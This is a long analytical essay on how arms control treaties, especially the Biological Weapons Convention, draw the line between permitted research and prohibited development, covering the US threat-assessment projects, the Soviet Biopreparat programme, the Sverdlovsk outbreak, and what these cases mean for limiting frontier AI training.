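# Drawing the line between permitted research and prohibited development in arms treaties and frontier AI

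## Why treaties separate research from development

An arms control treaty is an agreement in which potential enemies limit the weapons they might use against each other. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 such agreements since 1713. Most arms treaties do not restrict research, the work that produces knowledge. They forbid some later step, such as building, testing or deploying a weapon, so their drafters have to decide where research ends and development, the work of turning that knowledge into a usable weapon, begins. People who want to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, face the same decision.

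A case from 2001 illustrates the difficulty. The US Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to grow a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly engineered, because American officials feared it might defeat the vaccine they gave their troops. They had asked Russia for a sample but had not received one. The Pentagon argued that the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty against germ weapons, allows a state to keep limited quantities of an agent to study protection against it (Rhem, *DIA Hopes to Grow Anthrax Variant to Test Vaccine*, 2001). Some analysts doubted that the project was legal, but Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved it that October after a review found "no legal roadblocks" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Approves Development of Enhanced Anthrax*, 2001).

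A technician who grows a pathogen to test a vaccine does much the same work as one who grows it as the first step towards a bomb. Specialists use the term "dual use" for work, materials, tools or findings that serve both peaceful and prohibited ends. At this early stage the two projects differ only in purpose, and their quantities and equipment begin to differ later.

### The steps from research to use

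Statisticians have defined the first few steps more carefully than diplomats have. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which governments use to measure research spending, defines basic research as work done to gain knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create or improve products or processes. In a germ weapons programme, a study of how bacteria evade the immune system would be basic research, and finding out whether an altered strain defeats a vaccine would be applied research. Turning the strain into a powder that survives being sprayed would be development. The later steps are testing, large-scale production, deployment with military units, and use.

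Real programmes don't always follow this order. According to the OECD manual, development can inform basic research, and basic research can lead directly to a new product. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, a study of the Biological Weapons Convention, also finds no internationally accepted boundary between research and development.

The four treaties that matter most for this subject stop a state at different steps:

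- The Outer Space Treaty (1967) stops it at deployment: a party may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit.
- The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) stops it at development, for agents whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), from which the United States withdrew in 2002, stopped both superpowers at the development and testing of missile defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers on land.
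- The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) also stops a state at development, and backs the ban with inspections.

### Why negotiators leave research alone

Britain's 1969 draft of the biological weapons convention would have banned research "aimed at production" of the forbidden agents, and an earlier British paper would have opened suspicious research to international investigation. But American and Soviet diplomats left "research" out of the final text, as *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* recounts.

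Outsiders can tell very little about a project's purpose from the research itself. In 1970 a researcher tried to find features that separate offensive from defensive biological research, and concluded that this was perhaps possible, but that the verdict on any one project depended largely on what the observer already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme. The researcher admits that this is circular. In 1984 the lawyer Richard Falk complained that only intent separated the two kinds of research, and that this invited abuse. A Pentagon official replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write.

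Governments also want the research for themselves. President Nixon's 1969 order confined the American biological programme to defence, but still allowed research into the offensive aspects of germs where defenders needed to understand them. According to Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment*, US federal spending on civilian biodefence was $414 million at the time of the 2001 anthrax letters, and the request for 2005 was about $7.6 billion. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* argues that projects to assess future threats may make attacks more likely, because they weaken the norm against spreading disease deliberately. But a ban on research would have prohibited vaccine work as well as these projects.

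Inspecting a laboratory can also expose commercial and military secrets unrelated to the treaty. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections for this reason during the negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Two theories of arms control address this problem, and together they offer a way to judge any proposed line between research and development.

### Distinguishability and integration

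Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so dual use alone cannot explain why some treaties succeed and others fail. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) breaks dual use into two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the permitted version of an activity from the prohibited one. It depends on physical appearance, whether military and civilian products share a development path, how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can become the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Low distinguishability means inspectors have to look more closely, which exposes more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

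The two properties give four combinations. The table shows what Vaynman and Volpe found for each across 24 weapon technologies, which yield 29 episodes because some technologies changed character over time.

| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement: long-range missiles after 1970 (2 episodes) | Agreements with restricted inspections or none: warships, tanks, aircraft (16 episodes) |
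| **Hard to distinguish** | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections: nuclear material, chemical weapons (6 episodes) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements: cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970 (5 episodes) |

They rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. Long-range rockets are the most instructive case, because the rivals stayed the same while the technology changed. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles. At the time, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

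American spy satellites had also improved by then. Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 US intelligence estimate that stressed the physical differences between the rockets rather than better cameras. But in an earlier article, Vaynman and Andrew Coe credited satellite surveillance for the same success. Both changes probably helped, but we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception to Vaynman and Volpe's theory. Biotechnology falls in the theory's dead zone because its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones and it is widely used in the civilian economy, yet states signed a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the treaty is badly flawed because it has no verification, meaning measures by which one party satisfies itself that another is complying. That is fair, but it narrows the theory's claim, because states sometimes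 sign bans they cannot check. The theory is better at predicting whether a ban will be verifiable than whether states will sign one.

### What inspections give away

The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that by agreeing to arm less. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they rarely agree because inspections that prove compliance may also help an enemy plan an attack. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain the lack of agreements, since a state could prove its good faith by letting inspectors go anywhere.

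Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Let $\tau$ be the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded. The first state keeps to the deal only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W - V) - k$$

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. Success is worth $W$, compared with $V$ for a state that gets caught and punished. The left-hand side is what cheating puts at risk. The deal creates a surplus $S$ by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and the cheater loses its share when the new weapon appears or when monitors catch the attempt first. The factor $\delta$ discounts the future.

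A higher $\tau$ makes cheating less attractive, so there is a minimum level of monitoring, $\underline{\tau}$, below which no deal holds. There may also be a maximum, $\overline{\tau}$, above which the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep its word. If the watching state's own spies and satellites provide less than the minimum, a deal needs inspections, which can work only if $\underline{\tau} \le \overline{\tau}$. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no maximum, and a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat.

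In Iraq, for example, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and Special Security Office to confirm that he had given up his weapons programmes. The office was responsible for both hiding those programmes and protecting his life. The CIA, which was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. American officials took this as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

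Negotiators can also ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded it could not accept them on its own soil. Negotiators later narrowed inspectors' access and devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

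Critics of this approach start with the politics of negotiation. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they would enforce a deal. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that governments also negotiate to gain an advantage, using Nixon's handling of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as an example. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to gain it more cheaply through a deal. However, their model assumes that both sides know how an arms race would turn out. They often don't know this when the technology is new, and a government that expects to win has less reason to settle.

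### How frontier AI is made and used

A frontier AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and adjust them using thousands of specialised chips linked together in a data centre. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a program shifts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. The program repeats this across trillions of word fragments, called tokens. Developers then train the model further on worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers, so that it can answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer.

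Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, the main phase of training needs six operations per weight per token. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would finish in about 17 days. The largest training runs use far more compute than this.

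Developers can build a better model by using more chips or through algorithmic research, which looks for methods that make AI more capable, or cheaper to train, without more chips. Much of this research involves training small models to test new methods. A researcher testing an idea and an engineer building a product therefore run similar programs on the same kind of chip, and the main difference between the programs is their scale.

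The early steps of the weapons sequence have rough counterparts in AI. A small experiment is applied research, and a large training run looks like development. The later steps are harder to separate. A missile design needs a factory and a germ strain needs fermenters and a sprayer, but a trained model only needs to be copied, which is quick and cheap, and the chips that trained it can run many copies at once. Its developer can use those copies inside the company, including for the next round of algorithmic research, before outsiders know that the model exists. Even testing is hard to separate from development, since developers often learn what a model can do only by training it. A rule that begins at deployment would leave an observer little time to react.

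Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to fail. They argue that military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, and that states will not open up their algorithms for fear of what else these might reveal. The forecast deserves some caution because it goes beyond the evidence behind their theory. Their 29 episodes leave out technologies that only serve as components of weapons or improve their performance, as much military AI does. It also concerns the difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI, whereas a limit on the size of training runs would apply to both. Inspectors would need to find large groups of chips and learn how their owners use them, rather than judge what the finished software is for. Algorithmic research on a modest number of chips would be much harder to spot.

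For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. They concede that a state could then respond only after the damage is done, and by that time an AI developer could have thousands of copies of a model running.

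## The biological weapons ban: a line drawn by purpose

By 2021, 183 states had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, although it has no inspectors to check compliance. Its central rule, Article I, separates permitted from forbidden work mainly by purpose.

### The wording of Article I

Each party promises "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins (poisons that living things make, or synthetic copies of them) of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The promise also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such germs or toxins in war.

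The verbs cover everything from designing a weapon to storing it. "Otherwise acquire" applies to a state that buys its germs, and "retain" to one that keeps an old stock. Some states had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of germ weapons, but reserved the right to retaliate with them. In an introductory note on the treaty for the United Nations, Tuzmukhamedov (2021) takes "never in any circumstances" to mean that parties give up any such right.

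Article I does not list research among the activities it bans. It bans development, but the treaty does not define the term, so each government decides for itself when a study has become development. The words "offensive" and "defensive" do not appear in Article I either, although officials have argued in those terms ever since.

Among the permitted purposes, "prophylactic" refers to preventing disease, chiefly with vaccines, and "protective" can cover masks, detectors and air filters. The treaty leaves "other peaceful purposes" undefined. The joint American and Soviet draft of 5 August 1971, reproduced in CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*, allowed only "prophylactic or other peaceful purposes". Negotiators added "protective" before they settled the final text on 28 September. Governments that study germ weapons to defend against them now rely heavily on that word.

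### The proposal to ban research

Britain's working paper of August 1968 proposed a ban on research aimed at production, so even the rule on research depended on purpose. The paper would also have given civil health authorities access to any work that might arouse suspicion, and let the public scrutinise it as far as military and commercial secrecy allowed. Britain's draft of July 1969, which CBW Events also reproduces, required parties "not to conduct, assist or permit" research aimed at production.

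American officials were struggling with the same distinction in private. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a National Security Council group met that October and asked for a policy on the British draft and a clearer account of how offensive and defensive work differed. Milton Leitenberg, who had looked for such differences in 1970, quotes the reply in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. Officials agreed that even a purely defensive programme would need some offensive research and development, but they thought it would concentrate on basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, while an offensive programme would concentrate on mass production and new weapons.

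President Nixon's order, which allowed research into offensive aspects, followed on 25 November. Its text, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), also endorsed the "principles and objectives" of the British draft but asked officials for separate advice on the draft's specific provisions. Another memorandum from that month, *National Security Decision Memo* (1969), set out a policy of supporting international efforts to limit other countries to defensive research and development too.

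The joint draft that the superpowers presented in 1971 no longer banned research. According to Hansard (1971), the parliamentary record, a British minister said that November that the treaty stemmed directly from a Soviet redraft of the previous March. None of these documents explains the omission. The most likely reason is that the United States had just reserved a right to research that outsiders could easily mistake for weapons work. Under the British wording, it could have answered an accusation only by opening its laboratories. Soviet leaders, who went on to build a huge secret weapons programme, had no reason to want such accusations either.

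The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't list research among the activities it prohibits, but its ban on acquiring and retaining agents indirectly restricts laboratory research, because a microbiologist cannot experiment on a germ without holding some of it. That ban doesn't cover paper studies or computer models.

### How the general purpose criterion works

Specialists call the rule on agents the general purpose criterion. It bans agents unless their type and quantity fit a permitted purpose. The biological treaty has no list of banned germs, because a list would soon go out of date and would stop hospitals and vaccine makers from holding the organisms they work on. The Chemical Weapons Convention later adopted a version of the criterion.

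Suppose a laboratory keeps a few dozen vials of an anthrax strain to test a vaccine on animals. Its staff have recorded how many animals they will expose and how much of the strain they need in reserve. The laboratory complies with the treaty because anthrax infects people, which is a good reason to hold the strain, and the planned tests account for the amount. Now suppose an army keeps several tonnes of the same strain in refrigerated bunkers. No vaccine test needs nearly that much, so the army is in breach even if nobody has built a bomb to put it in.

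A small stock can also break the rule because of its type. If the laboratory altered its strain to defeat the vaccine, even one vial would need a new justification. The staff might say they wanted to develop a better vaccine, but a weapons designer could give the same reason.

An outsider can more easily compare a stock with the reason its owner gives for it than judge the owner's intent. For large stocks this comparison is often enough, because vaccine makers need far less agent than an army does. One specialist whom Leitenberg cites thought that 50 or 100 pounds of agent would be a definite sign of an offensive programme.

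Quantity limits suit biological agents less well than uranium or nerve gas, because living agents multiply. A population grows about a million-fold in 20 doublings and about a billion-fold in 30. An observer can therefore infer much less from a small stock, since a government could keep a lawful sample and a civilian fermentation plant, and grow a stockpile only when it expected a war. The Soviet Union maintained production sites for this kind of mobilisation.

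Governments have not agreed on a numerical limit. In 2002 the Pentagon told the *Washington Post* that it set no quantitative thresholds for its agents, though the amounts were "generally small". An Indian defence official said that year that India needed small amounts to produce safeguards and that no convention prevented this. Both statements may have been true, but other governments could not have checked them against the text of Article I.

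### Copying a weapon in order to study it

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects that tested the limits of the treaty. Officials called them threat assessment, meaning work to find out what an enemy could do.

| Project | Sponsor | What it involved | Part of Article I at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | A contractor rebuilt a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb that a warhead releases, and tested it with a harmless substitute for germs | Means of delivery |
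| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon | A team bought ordinary equipment, built a small production plant and made a harmless substitute, partly to see whether anyone would notice | Equipment |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | The plan, described earlier, to grow the altered Russian anthrax strain and test the American vaccine against it | Type and quantity of agent |

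The Bush administration argued that all three were legal because their intent was defensive. CIA lawyers had already cleared Clear Vision, although officials questioned it three times between mid-1999 and early 2001. It was the only one of the three to reach the National Security Council, which approved it over the objections of a State Department legal adviser. CIA officials pointed out that the bomblets had no fuses, so they were not working weapons. Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, replies that the testers must have set them off somehow to measure how the contents spread.

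Rosenberg's main objection is that the treaty's wording makes an exception for protective purposes only in the ban on agents, not in the ban on delivery systems. She argues that "designed to use" germs for hostile purposes cannot mean "intended to use" them, because the drafters feared that a government losing a war would use whatever it had, regardless of why it had built it. There is also a practical reason to treat delivery systems more strictly, since germs have many peaceful uses and a germ bomblet has hardly any. Tucker reports that several legal scholars took the same view as Rosenberg, because a state could otherwise assemble every component of a weapon while claiming the work was defensive.

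American lawyers can answer that the ban covers only equipment designed "for hostile purposes", and that a test model has no such purpose. The drafting history gives the critics a little support. Britain's 1969 draft banned equipment "the purpose of which" was to help the hostile use of germs, whereas the final treaty refers to how the equipment is "designed", and a copied bomblet has the same design whoever orders it. But we don't know whether the negotiators meant anything by the change.

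The critics also have a good case that Clear Vision was development. The US National Science Foundation's definition of development, which Leitenberg quotes, includes making prototypes, and the contractor used existing knowledge to make some. Leitenberg suggests that the boundary could be the point where experimenters first combine an agent, or a harmless substitute, with a munition or a spraying device. Clear Vision would have crossed this boundary, but he doubts that governments would agree to it.

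The other two projects are harder to condemn. Bacchus made a harmless product with equipment that anyone could buy, so its critics would have to show that the plant itself was designed for hostile use. Jefferson involved an agent, and the treaty does allow protective work on agents. Testing a vaccine also takes only a small amount. Yet the Army's own medical laboratory had earlier decided not to repeat the Soviet experiment because it might violate the treaty.

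That caution was typical of earlier American practice. In 1975 a memorandum from the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, listed the permitted activities. They included vulnerability studies and work on protective equipment, but Tucker observes that the memorandum did not authorise new pathogens or new ways of turning them into weapons. In 1989 the Pentagon stated that its programme developed no weapons, "even defensive ones". The same year Colonel David Huxsoll, commander of the Army laboratory, told the Senate that the treaty clearly prohibited work on stabilising germs, spreading them and delivering them as a weapon. By 2001 officials read the treaty very differently, though its text had not changed.

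### The case for and against threat assessment

Threat assessment is useful because a laboratory test may be the only way to find out whether a vaccine still works against a strain like the Russian one. Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, defend such work as a critical part of biodefence, because officials can in principle use it to decide which countermeasures to research and buy first. With thousands of possible threats and a limited budget, the government has to set priorities.

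Tucker thinks this reasoning fails for weapons that nobody is known to have made. He believes that the terrorists of the time had only crude methods, and that scientists who try to imagine an enemy's next invention tend to assume the enemy thinks as they do. The work also frightens other governments, which can't verify American intentions and so respond to American capabilities with similar programmes. Those programmes in turn alarm the United States, a cycle that political scientists call a security dilemma.

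Tucker also worried that an insider would steal what the laboratories made. When he wrote in 2004, the anthrax letters of 2001, the only deadly anthrax attack in American history, had already suggested that this could happen. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters, and it closed the case in 2010. Ivins had died before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific review in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

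Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran a threat assessment office at the Department of Homeland Security, offered a narrower rule. His staff would not make germs more dangerous just to see what happened, he said, but might have to test a modification if validated information showed that somebody else had made it. His rule answers Tucker's complaint about imaginary weapons. It would also have allowed Jefferson, which was meant to copy a strain that Russian scientists had described. Foreign governments would still have to trust what the Americans said about the information, some of which would be secret.

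Leitenberg argues by comparing laboratories, tracing the same genetic techniques, often applied to the same organisms, through the Soviet weapons programme, Western defensive programmes and ordinary medical research. The comparison supports his 1970 finding that how observers judge a single project depends on what they already believe about the country. In the 1980s the journalist Charles Piller and the biologist Keith Yamamoto examined 329 American military projects and judged that 86 seemed the most explicitly offensive. They did not explain their criteria well enough for Leitenberg to reproduce the judgement, and a Pentagon scientist could have described much of the same work as vaccine development.

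Governments apply this benefit of the doubt unevenly. In 2002 a senior American official accused Cuba, without offering evidence, of having a limited offensive research and development effort. Leitenberg asks what distinguished the alleged Cuban experiments from the American ones. After the 2001 disclosures, a European official said that if the Americans had found such projects in another country, they would have been the first to object.

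Leitenberg and Tucker both recommend more openness. The parties to the treaty agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports on relevant activities, and expanded these in 1991, but the United States left all three projects out of its reports. Tucker proposes that governments declare even classified projects and withhold only the details that could help an attacker. This would largely answer the usual defence of secrecy, which is that disclosure would show terrorists where a country is vulnerable. The problem has persisted. *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) examines the Homeland Security centre that does this research, and attributes the controversy partly to a lack of public information about how officials choose the work and how scientists carry it out.

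### Drawing a line inside research

Because intent is hard to judge, scientists and officials have also tried to identify particular experiments that deserve special treatment. In an early attempt, Huxsoll told the Senate in 1989 that basic research on a germ would look much the same in any programme, but later work would differ. A vaccine developer tries to weaken the germ, while a weapons developer tries to strengthen it and grow far more of it. This distinction is useful for the later stages, but it doesn't cover the difficult case of a defensive scientist who strengthens a germ to test a vaccine.

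In November 2002, a group of non-governmental organisations proposed stricter rules in a draft code, which Rosenberg reproduces. Under the code, nobody could build a delivery device suited to hostile use, for any purpose, or create a new agent to assess a threat. Scientists could handle agents in weapon-like form only on a laboratory bench, and only for a few medical and detection purposes. The code would have forbidden Clear Vision. Jefferson might have complied with the rule on new agents, since the Russian strain reportedly existed already, but its secrecy would have violated another part of the code.

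Meanwhile, a civilian experiment had shown that people with no interest in weapons could produce dangerous results. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that a mouse virus they had altered could, unexpectedly, kill vaccinated mice. A committee of the US National Academies responded by listing seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a germ resist drugs, spread more easily or escape detection. The committee wanted scientists to review such work before it began, but did not propose banning it.

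The list shifted the question from what a scientist intends to what an experiment might produce. Outsiders can discuss that more easily, but the answer is still a prediction, and the Australians had not predicted their result. The American government then set up an advisory board on dual use research. Leitenberg complained that the board had no real authority and would consider neither privately funded work nor classified government research, where he expected to find the most troubling cases.

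Later disputes have centred on "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Much of it is harmless, so the argument concerns experiments that might make a germ more deadly or more contagious. Supporters say these experiments help scientists recognise a coming pandemic and prepare vaccines, while opponents fear that an accident could start a pandemic. The US government paused funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017, then began reviewing it case by case.

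In May 2024 the White House science office issued a broader policy for federally funded research. It classified research by both the organism and the result that researchers could reasonably expect. One category covered work with listed agents that could be expected to produce any of nine kinds of result, such as greater resistance to treatment. A stricter category covered work likely to create or enhance a germ with pandemic potential, which needed approval from the funding department as well as the researcher's own institution. The policy did not ban either category outright, but scientists had to set out the risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks.

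President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, paused it in the United States, and gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order covered work that could have "significant societal consequences" and would "seek or achieve" any of seven results. The word "achieve" brings in accidents like the Australian one, but a scientist who gets a forbidden result by accident learns only after breaking the rule that it applied. The order also did not specify how large a consequence had to be to count as significant.

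The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had to apply this definition to thousands of grants. It suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis, and many microbiologists complained that the definition was too vague. Someone who studies how a common bacterium becomes resistant to a drug may well produce a resistant bacterium in the process. The science office missed its early September 2025 deadline for a new policy.

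### Where work on mirror bacteria should stop

A proposal about mirror bacteria avoids some of these difficulties because it concerns an organism that nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might have few natural predators. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to make one. The group thought it was probably at least a decade away.

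They proposed that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They also said funders should refuse to support research aimed at creating them. The group did not want to restrict work on individual mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention would be a poor substitute for this rule, because a scientist who sincerely wanted to use mirror bacteria in medicine could claim a peaceful justification for making them.

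A ban on the finished mirror bacterium is fairly easy to define, but it applies very late, when a laboratory may already have all the parts. A ban on research with that "goal" applies earlier but again depends on intent. Scientists who met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 therefore discussed stopping points along the way. One candidate is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the molecular machine that builds proteins in a cell. A laboratory that could make one would have taken a large step towards a mirror organism, whatever its purpose.

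A mirror ribosome, however, is not alive and could not spread by itself. Some researchers want to build one because it could make long mirror-image proteins much more cheaply than chemists can now. Banning the ribosome too would leave a wide margin before the dangerous organism, but would sacrifice some of the drugs that the original proposal set out to protect.

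## How the biological line was broken and why inspections were never agreed

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that were official keepers of the Biological Weapons Convention. When it ratified the treaty in 1975, it stated that it had no biological weapons, but it was building the largest germ weapons programme in history. The Communist Party's Central Committee had approved the programme's expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the treaty, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

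### Biopreparat and its cover stories

Soviet scientists had worked on germ weapons since 1928, using traditional breeding and selection. In 1971 a few senior members of the Academy of Sciences told the Central Committee that genetic engineering could succeed where those methods had failed. In slides summarising their history of the programme (CISSM, University of Maryland, 2013), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas say they think the scientists mainly wanted money for molecular genetics.

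The government gave much of the new work to Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines. Together with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, it ran 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and the army tested weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make agents if a major war seemed near, and within a year they could have produced thousands of tonnes. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, but the stockpiles still held only older strains, none of them genetically modified.

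Each Biopreparat institute had two cover stories, which officials called legends. Outsiders were told that the institute did civilian work, and about 15% of its work was civilian. Staff with a low security clearance were told that it also worked on defence against germ weapons. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. The legends matched the peaceful and protective purposes that Article I permits, so almost everyone an inspector questioned would have given a lawful explanation. Some of them may have believed it, although Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, thought only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

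Scientists at the military institutes knew about the treaty, but their superiors told them that the Americans were cheating too. The FBI and the US Army had spread this story through a double agent, who told Soviet intelligence until mid-1971 that the United States had secretly kept its offensive programme after 1969. Leitenberg found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee documents he obtained, so it may not have affected the Soviet decision.

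### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology institute in the city.

Outsiders found the Soviet account hard to refute because livestock south of the city really had died of anthrax. Files published by the National Security Archive show that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who reviewed the intelligence reports for the US government, at first doubted the American explanation. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, the form that tainted meat would cause. Several American scientists found their account plausible but wanted more evidence.

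Meselson could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the government had used to pay compensation. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) maps where 66 patients had probably been in the first week of April and places 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients from other districts had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip that day but rarely did again that month. Animals had died in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away.

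Tainted meat could not explain this pattern, so the study established where the anthrax came from and, almost certainly, the day it escaped. The map could not show what the institute was using the anthrax for. Officials there said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the treaty allows. The team calculated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped, an amount a vaccine laboratory could easily hold.

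### What defectors revealed

The West learned the full scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992.

Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990. Alibek delivered Biopreparat's draft reply to the Soviet foreign ministry, where a deputy minister said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". British and American leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as 15 times over the next 14 months. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it.

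The same documents suggest that inspections can influence a government before any inspector arrives. In November 1986 the Politburo began planning to destroy the germ stockpiles and the machines for filling weapons with them. CISSM's slides attribute this to the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Soviet leaders expected to bring foreign visitors to their sites. Military officials delayed the work, and the plan did not cover advanced research. The prospect of inspection therefore pushed the programme back towards the stages that a government can most easily explain as peaceful.

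### The British, American and Russian visits

In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. They saw aerosol test chambers and far more capacity for handling dangerous germs than the stated civilian work seemed to require. Their hosts kept them out of some laboratories and continued to deny that a weapons programme existed. Soviet experts toured American sites that December.

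Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to end, but left the same military officials in charge. After more defectors reported that work was continuing, the three governments signed a joint statement in September 1992, in which Russia promised access to its military biological sites. Over the next 18 months, visitors went to several more of its nominally civilian sites.

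These visits confirmed what the British and Americans already believed, but the visitors found no weapons. Soviet workers had removed the filling machines and destroyed the stockpiles between 1989 and 1991. Most of the remaining equipment had a peaceful use. A plant at Pokrov that was ready to switch to weapons production had fermenters and egg incubators, which vaccine makers also need. The visitors could argue that a plant was too large or too heavily protected for its stated purpose, and the Russians could reply that Soviet planners often built more than they needed.

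The visits to military sites never took place. The 1992 statement had promised each side similar access to the other's facilities, and Russian negotiators used that promise to stall. They insisted on settling definitions and detailed rules before any visit, and they asked to inspect American military medical laboratories overseas. The talks had collapsed by 1996. David Kelly, a British expert who took part, concluded that the process had produced evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991 but had "failed dramatically" because Russia would not fully acknowledge them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention*.

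Western aid achieved more at the civilian sites, though the three main military institutes stayed closed. American and European programmes paid former weapons scientists to do other work, and the foreigners who ran the programmes gained regular access to the laboratories. They could see what the scientists did from month to month, which was much better evidence of purpose than a short tour.

### Iraq under compulsory inspection

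UN inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. A new body, the UN Special Commission, could enter any site without warning, question staff, take samples, copy documents and fly over the country. Iraq had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, as part of the ceasefire terms.

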